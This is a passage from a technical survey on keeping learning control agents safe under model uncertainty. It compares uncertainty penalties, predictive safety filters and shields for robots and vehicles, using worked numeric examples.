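The weights help explain why the soft cost failed at the largest bump. At an uncertainty of 0.15 it adds only 150, which a planner may accept to keep up its speed. Just above 0.15, the combined cost exceeds 10,150. The soft cost alone also didn't make the ride consistently gentler, since the average roll rate was slightly higher than with no penalty. These results come from one simulated course, but they suggest that a penalty proportional to uncertainty can be too weak where the vehicle most needs it.

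### Penalties during training

An agent can also learn caution in advance, by training a policy inside a learned model with a penalty for uncertainty. In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (2019), Henaff, Canziani and LeCun trained a driving policy on traffic predicted by a model learned from highway recordings. They repeated each prediction with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and added the variance of the results to the training cost. This pushes the policy to stay close to situations the recordings cover.

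The problem is worst in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot test its plans in the real environment. MOPO, introduced by Yu and colleagues in 2020, subtracts a penalty λσ from each simulated reward. If λσ is always at least as large as the reward the agent could lose through the model's error, the penalised total is a lower bound on the policy's true expected reward. In practice nobody knows the model's error everywhere, so MOPO uses the standard deviations its networks predict, which makes the penalty a heuristic that no longer guarantees the bound.

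MOReL, introduced by Kidambi and colleagues in the same year, ends the simulated episode with a fixed loss κ if the networks' disagreement about a state-action pair exceeds a threshold. Consider an episode of 100 steps, each worth one point, in which the agent takes a single uncertain step at step 30. With σ = 3 and λ = 1, MOPO subtracts 3 points and the agent can still finish with 97. Under MOReL it keeps about 30 points, minus κ. The agent therefore also loses all the reward it could have earned after the uncertain step, which makes such a step much harder to justify early in an episode than near the end.

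*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies MOPO's penalty to a simulated four-legged robot. Without the penalty, the policy earned more reward inside the learned model but visited more uncertain states. A higher penalty weight λ lowered the policy's reward in the model and brought it closer to its reward in the simulator.

### When the reward outbids the penalty

Suppose plan A has a predicted reward of 10 and a total uncertainty of 3. Plan B has a reward of 6 and an uncertainty of 0.5.

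| Setting | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 | A |
| λ = 2 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 6 − 1 = 5 | B |
| λ = 2, all rewards doubled | 20 − 6 = 14 | 12 − 1 = 11 | A |

The planner prefers B only if λ(U_A − U_B) > R_A − R_B, so here λ must exceed 4/2.5 = 1.6. If the rewards double, A's advantage in reward also doubles and λ must exceed 3.2, even though A is no safer than before. The rewards can grow like this when an engineer rescales the reward function or gives the robot a more valuable task. Tian and colleagues derive the same inequality for a penalty meant to steer a planner away from plans that work only in the model.

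Another weakness of summing uncertainty over the plan is that the total can hide a single very uncertain step. Thirty steps with an uncertainty of 0.1 each add up to 3, the same as one step with an uncertainty of 3 and twenty-nine with none, but the robot may fall over on that one step. A threshold at each step, like the one Kim and colleagues use, can reject the second plan and allow the first.

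### Penalties in latent world models

Several planners from 2026 adjust the penalty's weight automatically. Tian and colleagues multiply the penalty by β·s_J/s_P, where s_J is the standard deviation of the predicted costs among the current candidates and s_P is that of their penalties. If all rewards double, the weight doubles too. In the example above, λ rises from 2 to 4, A scores 20 − 12 = 8 and B scores 12 − 2 = 10, so the planner still chooses B. However, the weight depends on which plans are sampled. If all the candidates are almost equally uncertain, s_P is small and trivial differences between their penalties are weighted heavily.

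One test of such a penalty used a simulated task called Wall, in which an agent plans from images how to get through a door into another room. Without replanning, ordinary CEM solved 39% of 148 problems. Penalising disagreement among five predictors raised this to 61%. A different penalty raised it to 76%. This one uses a small network to infer the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and penalises plans whose actions don't match. But the extra penalty can do harm where the planner already works well. On a pushing task with another world model, success fell from 67% to 52%.

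Spieler and Behnke (2026) also report mixed results in *Dream-MPC*. They measure uncertainty with several value functions, networks that estimate how much reward will follow a given state and action. At each step, the penalty is 0.01 times the mean of these estimates times their standard deviation. They added this penalty to two existing MPPI planners, TD-MPC2 and BMPC, and measured average scores in three groups of simulated tasks.

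| Task group | TD-MPC2 | With penalty | BMPC | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (movement) | 657 | 652 | 711 | 712 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| HumanoidBench (humanoid robot) | 761 | 166 | 769 | 608 |

Each score averages only three training runs, so the small differences mean little. The large drop on HumanoidBench comes almost entirely from one reaching task, where TD-MPC2's score fell from 5,037 to 399. This task has by far the largest scores in the group, and the way the penalty scales may be partly responsible for the drop. If all the value estimates double, their mean and standard deviation also double, and the penalty quadruples. The penalty therefore becomes stricter as rewards grow, which is the opposite of what happened with plans A and B.

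In Spieler and Behnke's own planner, which improves five candidate plans by following the model's gradients, removing the penalty made little difference on three of four tasks. On the fourth, pressing a button, removing it raised success from 67% to 100%. All these experiments measure task reward, so they show how much reward caution loses but not how many accidents it prevents.

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) penalises disagreement only in the estimated value at the end of the plan. Its coefficient rises when disagreement is high compared with recent planning steps. This adapts to the task, but after a robot has spent a while in unfamiliar conditions, the recent steps will also have high disagreement, and the coefficient will fall again. *K-PWM* (2026) carries the spread of the predicted latent states forward step by step and adds it to MPPI's cost. ELVIS instead changes how it calculates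 the reward. Where uncertainty is high, it relies less on the later steps of a long rollout and more on value estimates made earlier in the plan.

### What a penalty can promise

A constraint sets a maximum uncertainty, and sometimes no value of λ has the same effect. Suppose there is also a plan C, with a reward of 7 and an uncertainty of 1.5, and the engineer wants the highest reward with an uncertainty of at most 2. The right choice is C. But if λ is below 1.6 the planner chooses A, which breaks the limit, and if λ is above 1.6 it chooses B, which has a lower reward than C. At exactly 1.6, A and B tie at 5.2 while C scores 4.6.

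Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a continuous version of this result for training neural networks, but the mathematics applies equally to planning. They also argue that an explicit limit improves accountability. If uncertainty must stay below 2, anyone can check whether the system meets the requirement, and raising the limit to 3 is a visible decision. Lowering λ also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

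A penalty can act more like a constraint if it applies only to the excess over the limit. With a penalty of 4 per unit above 2, A scores 10 − 4 = 6, B scores 6 and C scores 7, so the planner correctly chooses C. *CSPO* (2026) notes that some penalties with a sharp corner at the limit can match a constraint exactly with a finite coefficient, whereas smooth ones, such as a squared excess, generally need an infinite one. The finite coefficient still has to be large enough. If the rewards double, a coefficient of 4 gives A 16 and C 14, and A keeps beating C until the coefficient reaches 6. Very large coefficients, however, can make a reinforcement learning agent overly cautious.

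The main argument for penalties is that the planner can always return a plan. If a robot is already in unfamiliar territory, every route may exceed the uncertainty limit. A strict constraint then rejects them all, and the robot needs a separate fallback policy. A penalised planner can still choose the least uncertain route. For this reason, Dyro and colleagues penalise the amount by which a plan violates their state constraints. The planner satisfies the constraints when it can and otherwise keeps the violation as small as possible.

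Penalties also make caution a matter of degree. A limit of 2 treats uncertainties of 0.1 and 1.9 alike, while a planner with a penalty chooses the lower one unless the reward justifies the difference. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit soft preferences like this, but object to using them for non-negotiable requirements. Kim and colleagues combine soft and hard costs, which gives the planner graded caution and something close to a limit, although even their hard cost is finite and a large enough reward could outweigh it.

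With any positive penalty weight λ, the planner will never choose a plan if another candidate offers at least as much reward with less uncertainty. But the penalty only ranks candidates against one another, so if only one plan is available, the planner executes it however uncertain it is. A penalty can therefore steer a machine away from danger, but it cannot by itself make the machine stop. To turn the penalty into an anticipatory trigger, the engineer has to add an uncertainty limit above which the planner must reject even its best plan.

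## Predictive safety filters that require a safe and well-modelled plan

A predictive safety filter allows an action only if it can find a complete safe plan that begins with that action. The filter does not consider reward, so a risky action can't pass just because its expected reward is high. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents such a filter, designed to work with any reinforcement learning agent or a human operator.

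### Finding the closest safe action

Write u_L for the action that the agent proposes. At every time step, the filter searches for a sequence of N actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} that minimises ‖u_L − u₀‖, the distance between the proposed action and the first action of the plan. The plan has to meet four conditions:

- Each predicted state follows from the previous one according to the model, starting from the measured state.
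- Every state lies in the allowed set S and every action in the allowed set A.
- Every state-action pair lies in the region where the model is reliable.
- The last state lies in the terminal set T, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

The machine executes u₀, and the filter solves the problem again at the next step. If some valid plan begins with the proposed action, the distance is zero and the action passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest action that begins a valid plan.

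Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 18 m from a wall. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² and changes its acceleration once a second, and the filter plans three seconds ahead. The terminal set contains every state in which the car is standing still in front of the wall, since it can stay there with the brake on. The agent proposes to hold its speed. The car would then cover 10 m in the first second and need another 10 m to stop, which is 2 m more than it has. The closest action that works is to brake at 1 m/s². The car then covers 9.5 m in the first second, 6.5 m in the next while braking at 5 m/s², and 2 m in the last while braking at 4 m/s², stopping just as it reaches the wall.

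### The last plan as a fallback

The filter should accept an action only if a safe action will still be available a second later. With an exact model, the accepted plan guarantees this. After the first second the car is where the plan predicted, so the remaining actions, braking at 5 and then 4 m/s², still stop it in time. If the solver finds no new plan, the filter follows the rest of the old one until the car reaches the terminal set.

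The rest of the old plan is one step too short. If the terminal controller keeps the system inside the terminal set, the filter can restore the plan to full length by adding one of that controller's actions to the end. A valid plan at one step then guarantees a valid plan at the next, a property called recursive feasibility. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow terminal sets that the system may leave under the terminal controller, so their filter shortens the horizon by a step each time it finds no full-length plan, and hands over to the terminal controller when the horizon reaches zero. Either way, one valid plan at the start is enough to keep the system safe from then on.

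Finding a terminal set can be hard, particularly for a robot in unfamiliar surroundings. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that such a robot has to construct the set while operating, because the set depends on the environment. For example, a stationary car is safe in front of a wall but not on a railway crossing.

The fallback argument also holds only if the machine ends up where the plan predicted, which isn't guaranteed with a learned model. Suppose the car's brakes deliver only 90% of the commanded deceleration. After the first second, the car is travelling at 9.1 m/s with 8.45 m left. If it follows the rest of the old plan, it hits the wall at 3.1 m/s. Even full braking would not prevent the crash, since the car now needs 9.2 m to stop. One second earlier, full braking would have stopped it with almost 7 m to spare.

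Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail in this way. They add a second optimisation problem, with soft constraints, that always has a solution and gradually steers the system back to states where the original filter works. Their evidence for this recovery comes from numerical examples.

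### Leaving room for model error

The 2018 filter allows for model error by tightening its constraints along the plan. If a constraint requires some quantity to be at most 1, the predicted value i steps ahead must be at most 1 − εᵢ, where

εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρⁱ)/(1 − √ρ).

The engineer chooses ε, the allowance for the first step. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback could shrink a deviation from the plan. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the allowance is 2% one step ahead, 20% ten steps ahead and 38% twenty steps ahead. As the plan gets older, each remaining state moves closer to the present and its limit loosens. The looser limit makes room for the error that has occurred since, so the rest of the old plan can be corrected and still satisfy the constraints.

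Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every ε there is an error bound ê such that, if the model's errors stay below ê and the first problem has a solution, the system stays safe for all time with a chosen probability. The theorem doesn't give a value for ê. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest lowering it until a large sample of simulated runs satisfies the constraints, so the bound is only as reliable as the simulations.

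An error bound that holds everywhere would usually be too large to use, so the filter plans only through the region where the model is reliable. This limits how far a learning agent can explore, but the region grows as the agent collects data.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging straight down (0°) to upright (180°) without passing 185°. The initial data covered only the area around the bottom. The terminal set contained slow movements within 30° of the bottom, where the pendulum is safe without torque. The sum of the model's standard deviations for angle and speed could not exceed 0.02. After eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, the pendulum reached the top without breaking a constraint, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the constraints.

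The model in this test was a Bayesian linear regression on nine polynomial terms. Schoellig and colleagues warn that such a model is overconfident if its terms can't represent the true dynamics. The filter would then treat a badly modelled region as reliable.

### From Gaussian processes to neural ensembles

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* derives its error bounds from a Gaussian process. Its planner, SafeMPC, surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid. If the edge of the ellipsoid is at most a distance l from its centre, the prediction error anywhere inside is at most

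βσ + (L₁/2)·l² + L₂·l.

The first term is the Gaussian process's confidence bound at the centre. The second covers the curvature of the physics model, and the third covers how much the unknown part of the dynamics can change between the centre and the edge. SafeMPC moves the ellipsoid forward one step, enlarges it by the sum of these terms and repeats. The last ellipsoid must fit inside a safe region with a known backup controller.

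SafeMPC chooses its own actions instead of correcting an agent's, but it can separate safety from performance by making one plan for the task and another for returning to the safe region. Both plans must begin with the same action. If no new return plan exists at the next step, SafeMPC follows the old one. The theorem guarantees that the system stays safe throughout its operation with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the complexity of the unknown dynamics has a known limit and β is calculated from that limit.

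On a simulated inverted pendulum, SafeMPC explored states where its model was uncertain, as long as it could return to the safe region within T steps. With T = 1 it could hardly leave the region. It gathered the most information with T = 4. With T = 5 the ellipsoids grew so large by the end of the plan that exploration became too cautious. The theoretical value of β can be very conservative, so these experiments used β = 2 instead, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them.

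Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. Their filter, X-MPSC, calculates a separate tube for each network. A plan is valid only if every tube satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal set. In their tests, larger ensembles led to fewer constraint violations, but because every tube must pass, a single inaccurate network can needlessly restrict the agent.

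X-MPSC doesn't need a known terminal set. It starts from 8,000 measurements collected by a simple, safe controller, which a robot sampling 50 times a second could gather in under three minutes. As training continues, it collects the states from which it has found valid plans and uses their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, as the terminal set. It waits several training rounds before using a new hull, to reduce model exploitation. However, the hull can contain states the filter has never checked, such as those between two separate groups of safe states.

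Gronauer and colleagues tested X-MPSC on a simulated pendulum, cart with a pole, two-jointed arm and drone. X-MPSC generally broke far fewer constraints than five reinforcement learning methods designed for safety, though one of them did about as well on the drone. Adding a physics model whose parameters were wrong by 20% cut violations by roughly another factor of ten. The filter typically failed to find a valid plan in at most 2% of steps, but on the arm this rose to about 39% in the worst case.

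The safety argument for X-MPSC holds only if the tubes contain the real system's path. Gronauer and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, since the networks are accurate only where they have data. The requirement to return to the terminal set keeps the agent fairly close to that data, but the filter does not check whether the networks are reliable along the plan.

### How UPSi checks the model as well as the plan

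Frauenknecht and colleagues designed UPSi to add this check. It combines an ensemble's predictions into a single tube and requires the whole tube to stay inside the certain set.

The combination gives more weight to networks that predict less noise. For B networks with means μ_b and noise variances σ_b², in one dimension,

1/σ̄² = (1/B) Σ 1/σ_b² and μ̄ = σ̄² · (1/B) Σ μ_b/σ_b².

Suppose one network predicts that a braking car will slow to 9.5 m/s, with a variance of 0.0025, and another predicts 9.8 m/s, with a variance of 0.01. The combined mean is 9.56 m/s, closer to the first prediction, and the combined noise variance is 0.004. The networks' disagreement, measured around this mean, is 0.031.

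UPSi then calculates the share of the total variance that is noise,

G = σ̄²/(σ̄² + disagreement).

This is the same quantity as Infoprop's K. Here it is 0.12, so most of the variance comes from the model's own uncertainty. A state-action pair belongs to the certain set if G, averaged over the state's dimensions, is at least a threshold ξ. In the earlier example with five networks, G was 0.98 on dry road and 0.11 on wet road, so a threshold of 0.9 would let the car plan across dry road but not wet road.

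Using a ratio makes ξ easy to tune, since it always lies between 0 and 1. But the disagreement the filter permits then grows in proportion to the noise variance the networks predict. Averaging over dimensions can also hide serious disagreement in one of them. The drone in the experiments has 12 state dimensions and a threshold of 0.9. If G is close to 1 in eleven dimensions and close to 0 in the twelfth, the average is about 0.92 and the pair passes.

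The centre of the tube follows the combined mean μ̄. Its shape is an ellipsoid, but in one dimension the calculation reduces to a rule for the distance w from the centre to the edge:

w(n+1) = |F|·w(n) + r·σ̄ + e(n).

F is the slope of the dynamics once feedback is included, and r is the number of standard deviations that the noise can reach. The last term, e(n), is the linearisation error. UPSi moves the tube forward as if the dynamics were a straight line near its centre, which can make the tube too narrow if they curve. With feedback gain K, the error is at most

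e(n) = (ℓ/2)(1 + |K|)²·w(n)² + ℓ_L·r·√(1 + K²)·w(n),

where ℓ limits how quickly the slope can change and ℓ_L limits how quickly the noise level can change.

The first part of e(n) grows with the square of the tube's width, so it matters little in a narrow tube but can dominate in a wide one. In the earlier corridor example, feedback made F equal to 0.9 and the tube levelled off at 0.1. If the dynamics curve slightly, with ℓ = 0.2, and the noise level stays constant, the tube levels off at 0.12. With ℓ = 0.4 it never levels off, so a long enough plan will always fail the test.

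A tube's centre can lie in the certain set while its edge lies outside, so UPSi requires a margin in G that grows with the size of the tube. If ℓ_G is the most that G can change per unit of distance, G at the centre must exceed ξ by at least ℓ_G·w·√(1 + K²). For w = 0.1, K = 0.2 and ℓ_G = 0.5, the margin is about 0.05, so if ξ is 0.9, G must be at least about 0.95 at the centre.

The terminal set begins as the region where a simple initial controller can hold the system. After each training episode, UPSi adds the tubes of all its valid plans. This is sound in principle because every state in these tubes has a proven route into the old terminal set. For example, if the car has a valid plan for stopping from 4 m/s at a distance of 2 m, a later plan can end in that state. The agent can then go further from its starting point without a longer planning horizon.

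### What the guarantee assumes

UPSi has a theorem that the tube contains every state the real system could reach. As in Infoprop, the theorem assumes that inside the certain set the networks have negligible bias (they are right on average) and don't underestimate the noise. The noise must also have a hard limit, and the engineer must know ℓ and ℓ_L.

Negligible bias is the most demanding of these assumptions. Disagreement determines whether a state-action pair belongs to the certain set, but it doesn't widen the tube. If all five networks predict 9.50 m/s and the car's true speed will be 9.75 m/s, G is close to 1 and UPSi builds a narrow tube around the wrong speed. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that the bias is typically negligible if the networks have enough capacity. But more capacity doesn't help if the data leave out something that affects the outcome, such as how wet the road is.

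Guaranteeing that a valid plan always exists requires further assumptions. As new data arrive, the model must never get worse anywhere in the certain set, and the certain set must never shrink. The terminal controller must keep whole tubes, as well as single states, inside the terminal set. After each replanning, the new tube must fit inside the old one.

### Tests of UPSi

Frauenknecht and colleagues first tested the tube calculation on Cartpole, a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it. They trained five networks on 30,000 runs, predicted a tube from one starting state, and simulated the real system 100,000 times from the same state. The tube contained the simulated paths throughout. This supports the mathematics but not the assumptions about the model, because they took the noise limit, ℓ and ℓ_L as known and assumed that the model was inside its certain set.

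They then used UPSi to protect a learning agent on three simulated tasks, with eight training runs per method on each. The pendulum had to swing up while avoiding an area on one side, the cart had to reach a target without dropping its pole, and the drone had to climb without tilting more than 10°. The agent learned with MBPO, a standard method that trains a policy on short rollouts of a learned model. They compared UPSi against MBPO with X-MPSC, MBPO without a filter, and SAC, which learns without a model. Agents trained with UPSi earned about as much reward as the others and violated fewer constraints during training than those trained with X-MPSC, most clearly on the cart and drone tasks.

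| Task | Filter | Steps with no valid plan in training | Steps filtered in evaluation | Solving time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | UPSi | 0.04% | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Pendulum | X-MPSC | 0.56% | 0–50% | 0.25–0.96 s |
| Cartpole | UPSi | 0.75% | 46–96% | 0.27–1.7 s |
| Cartpole | X-MPSC | 7.15% | 0–80% | 0.41–9.1 s |
| Drone | UPSi | 0.42% | 81–100% | 10–26 s |
| Drone | X-MPSC | 0.65% | 0–39% | 4.7–37 s |

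UPSi intervened more often than X-MPSC but also found a valid plan more often. Many of its corrections may have been tiny, since the filter always chooses the closest action that works. That would explain how the drone could learn its task while the filter changed at least 81% of its actions.

However, these comparisons use a simplified version of UPSi that loses the theorem's formal guarantee. It leaves out the linearisation error and the feedback controller. Only the centre of the tube has to stay in the certain set, and the constraints are soft, so the solver can violate them for a large penalty. The tube is also much smaller than a true reachable set. At each step, it covers 95% of the outcomes the model predicts on Cartpole, 70% on the pendulum and only 40% on the drone.

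The terminal set is also an approximation. UPSi removes outliers from the states where it found plans and fits a convex shape to the rest. Frauenknecht and colleagues advise engineers to check by hand that the shape is conservative enough. If the solver keeps failing and the old plan runs out, this version executes the agent's raw action with no protection, because the initial controller may not work throughout the enlarged set.

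The results show that a certainty check can reduce accidents in simulation, even in a simplified filter. Frauenknecht and colleagues name the simplifications and the slow solver as the main limitations. UPSi could run up to 25 times a second on the pendulum, but a real drone can't wait 10 seconds or more for each action. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same certain-set idea to train a filter policy in advance.

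### Filtering several proposed manoeuvres

Staying as close as possible to a single proposal can leave a machine safe but stuck. If the agent proposes to drive to a parking space behind a wall, the closest safe plan may be to stop at the wall, even if another space is free. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, instead let the policy propose several manoeuvres, each with a weight α_m. They represent each manoeuvre as a Gaussian around a predicted trajectory and choose the safe trajectory x that minimises

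−log Σ α_m N(x; μ_m, Σ_m),

where μ_m is the centre of manoeuvre m and Σ_m its covariance. If the constraints rule out trajectories near the most heavily weighted manoeuvre, the lowest cost may lie near another one. The filter can then switch without a separate rule.

Jun and Joa tested this on a simulated car with four parking spaces and static obstacles. In 50 scenarios a wall blocked the initially preferred side, and in another 50 that side was open. With a two-second horizon, their filter reached a space in 99 of the 100 scenarios. A filter that followed only the most heavily weighted manoeuvre succeeded in all 50 open scenarios and none of the blocked ones. Filtering the four manoeuvres separately and choosing the best result succeeded in 17 open scenarios and no blocked ones. None of the filters allowed a collision. Their filter took about 80 milliseconds per step, within the car's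 100-millisecond control cycle.

The filter uses a known vehicle model, so these tests don't measure how well it works with learned dynamics. It also has no terminal set and doesn't guarantee recursive feasibility. That matters less in this simulation than it would on a road, because the simulated car can go from full speed to a standstill in one 0.1-second step.

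## Shields that block actions by simulation or by estimated risk

A predictive safety filter optimises a new safe plan at every step, which can be too slow for a real machine. A shield can avoid this search by simulating a backup policy that an engineer chose in advance, or by looking up the risk of each action in a table computed before the machine starts.

### Simulating a backup policy

In 2021, Osbert Bastani published model-predictive shielding, which tests each proposed action with one simulation. The shield needs a backup policy and an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves while the backup policy controls it. The shield predicts the state after the proposed action, then simulates the backup policy from there for up to N steps. If the simulated system reaches the invariant set without failing first, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy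 takes over.

The car from the previous section is travelling at 10 m/s and is 18 m from a wall, with one decision per second. The backup policy is to brake at 5 m/s² until the car stops. The agent proposes to hold its speed, which would leave the car 8 m from the wall after one second. The backup policy would then need 10 m to stop the car, so the shield rejects the action and brakes at 5 m/s² instead. A second later the car is moving at 5 m/s with 10.5 m left, and the agent again proposes to hold its speed. This would leave 5.5 m, and the backup policy would need only 2.5 m, so the shield lets the agent drive again.

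The predictive filter solved the same problem by braking at just 1 m/s² in the first second. Model-predictive shielding needs much less computation, but it can only choose between the agent's action and the backup policy's.

As with the predictive filter, every allowed action leaves a working backup if the simulation is right. But Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, points out that Bastani's method assumes known dynamics without randomness. A later statistical version, by Bastani and colleagues, draws many simulated runs from a known random model. Showing with confidence 1 − δ that the chance of failure is at most ε takes about

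log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − ε)) + 1

runs, all of them safe. For ε = 0.01% and δ = 1%, that is about 46,000 runs for every action the agent proposes.

### Recovery with a learned Gaussian process

Goodall replaces the known model with a Gaussian process that learns from the agent's own experience, and replaces the 46,000 runs with one calculation. The shield tests an action as follows:

1. It starts from the measured state, with a small Gaussian around it for sensor noise.
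2. It predicts the effect of the agent's action and then of the backup policy, usually for 20 steps, using moment matching to carry the mean and variance forward.
3. It draws an ellipsoid around each predicted state, meant to contain the true state with probability 1 − ε.
4. It allows the action if every ellipsoid lies among the allowed states and the last one lies inside the invariant set.

The backup policy is a linear controller that pushes the system towards a resting point. Because the controller is linear, step 2 has exact formulas. On a simulated cart with a pole, checking a 20-step recovery with these formulas took 1.7 seconds, while drawing 5,000 samples took 36 seconds and could only support a limit of about 0.1%.

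The safety bound comes from adding up the risk at each step. If every allowed action has at most a 0.01% chance of leaving the system unrecoverable, the chance of failure is at most 200 × 0.01% = 2% over 200 steps and 10% over 1,000 steps. A task with no fixed end needs risk limits that shrink over time. One choice is a limit of 6ε/(π²t²) at step t, which adds up to ε over an endless run. With ε = 2%, the limit is 1.2% at the first step and 0.00012% at the hundredth.

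The bound assumes that the engineer supplies a backup policy and an invariant set that are correct for the real system, that the Gaussian process has reliable error bounds, and that the predicted states follow a Gaussian distribution. Goodall tested the last assumption with 5,000 samples per step. The predictions for the cart mostly passed, but on tasks where a point had to steer around obstacles, they failed from about the twelfth step of the recovery. With so many samples, even a small departure from a Gaussian fails the test, but a small departure can matter when a limit of 0.01% concerns the far tail of the distribution. The shield also checks each ellipsoid separately, and the chance of leaving at least one of 20 ellipsoids can be up to 20 times the chance of leaving a single one.

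On ten simulated tasks, the shield prevented every violation by the end of training. On seven of them, it also earned the highest reward of the methods that never broke a constraint. Two of those competing methods were versions of model-predictive shielding that had the exact dynamics and faced no disturbances. On some tasks, caution greatly reduced the reward. When the cart earned reward for moving while it balanced the pole, the shielded agent scored 31. PPO-Lag, a method that only penalises violations during training, scored 171 but failed in 19% of episodes.

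Violations occurred early in training, when the Gaussian process had too little data for its error bounds to be reliable, so the shield is weakest at that stage.

The hardest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state dimensions. The shield overrode the agent at every step, so the robot stayed upright for the full 1,000 steps and never hopped. The linear controller could guarantee balance only in a tiny region around the upright position, so almost every other state looked unrecoverable. Goodall concludes that the method's usefulness depends critically on the backup policy and the size of its invariant set.

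### Rules that depend on the past

Some safety rules cannot be checked from the current state alone. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and a rule might require it to surface within 30 steps of picking one up. A single image of the submarine does not show how long the diver has been on board.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) handles such rules with a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as events occur. For the diver rule, the automaton is a counter with 31 states. The shield adds the automaton's state to the environment's state, so breaking the rule means entering a failure state. This works for any rule whose violations a finite automaton can recognise, including safety rules written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until".

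RECREG learns its backup policy, so an engineer does not have to supply one. It trains one policy to earn reward and the backup policy only to minimise the chance of ever breaking the rule. The shield allows an action if the chance of a violation, after taking it and then following the backup policy, is below the limit for that step. When training the reward policy, RECREG gives rejected actions a value of zero, so the policy learns to stop proposing actions the shield will block.

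The risk limits for all steps have to add up to the total risk allowed. Dividing a total of 5% equally over 100 steps gives 0.05% each, which is usually too strict. Another approach is to keep a running budget, but subtracting an action's whole future risk counts some of that risk twice. For example, if an action has a total risk of 3%, of which 0.1% is the risk of failing immediately, most of the 3% comes from later steps and will be subtracted again there. RECREG avoids this by subtracting only the immediate 0.1%.

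When RECREG has to learn the transition probabilities, its guarantee requires a lot of data. For a recovery of H steps and an error allowance of ε′, the agent must visit every state-action pair on the order of (H/ε′)² × |S| times, where |S| is the number of states. With 20 steps, an allowance of 1% and 100 states, that is 400 million visits to each pair, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. These pairs include the dangerous actions the shield is meant to prevent. Such worst-case figures are usually pessimistic, and in small simulated environments RECREG met its safety target in almost all cases. The exceptions were mostly environments with more states.

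### Sampling from a latent world model

An agent that sees only images can run the simulation inside a world model. Approximate model-based shielding, which Goodall and Belardinelli introduced in 2023, samples many rollouts in the model's latent space and overrides the agent if the share that break the safety rule exceeds a threshold. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) reports that the method scored higher and broke fewer rules than an earlier latent shield on five Atari games.

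These rollouts follow the agent's current policy, whereas model-predictive shielding and RECREG simulate the backup policy. The choice affects when the shield intervenes. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 30 m from a wall, and the agent's policy would drive into it. If the rollouts reach more than three seconds ahead, they end in a crash and the shield intervenes at once. A shield that simulates the backup policy can wait until the car is 20 m away, because until then the car can hold its speed for another second and still stop in time. Simulating the agent's policy gives an earlier warning, but it can also take control from a badly trained agent long before danger is close.

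For image-based tasks, RECREG uses the same kind of world model with an added network that predicts violations. On Seaquest, under both the diver rule and a rule about oxygen and collisions, it kept violations low and earned more reward than approximate model-based shielding and a penalty-based method. The safety results for small environments apply to these tasks only if the world model is accurate enough. If 20 of 500 rollouts end in a violation, the estimated risk under the model is about 4%. Running more rollouts makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct errors in the model.

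### Computing the lowest achievable risk

If the environment has a finite number of states, a shield can calculate its risks without sampling. The model is a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Let V(s, k) be the lowest achievable chance of failing within k steps from state s. It is always 1 in a failure state, and V(s, 0) is 0 everywhere else. The other values follow by working backwards:

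V(s, k) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, k − 1).

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the same sum for that one action, without the minimum. This is the probability of failing if the agent takes the action now and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold. V resembles a safety value function, but it is a probability instead of a margin.

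Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor beside an open staircase.

| Position | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Detour | Stays in the corridor |
| Corridor | Shortcut | 30% ends at the edge of the stairs, 70% stays in the corridor |
| Edge | Back away | 2% falls, 98% returns to the corridor |
| Edge | Walk on | 10% falls, 90% returns to the corridor |

At the edge, the safest action is to back away, which has a 2% risk. The risk of the shortcut is therefore 0.3 × 2% = 0.6%, and the detour has no risk. With a threshold of 1%, the shield allows the shortcut. If the robot ends up at the edge, both actions there exceed the threshold, so Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows only the less risky one, backing away.

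A threshold on each action does not limit the total risk. If the robot takes the shortcut 100 times and always backs away from the edge, it has a 45% chance of falling at least once.

The table of risks grows with the number of states, so engineers leave out every variable that doesn't affect safety. In one simulated streaming task, the agent manages a data buffer, but only a danger level and the time affect safety. Removing the buffer reduces the number of states from 44,440 to 2,222.

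### Shields built from estimated probabilities

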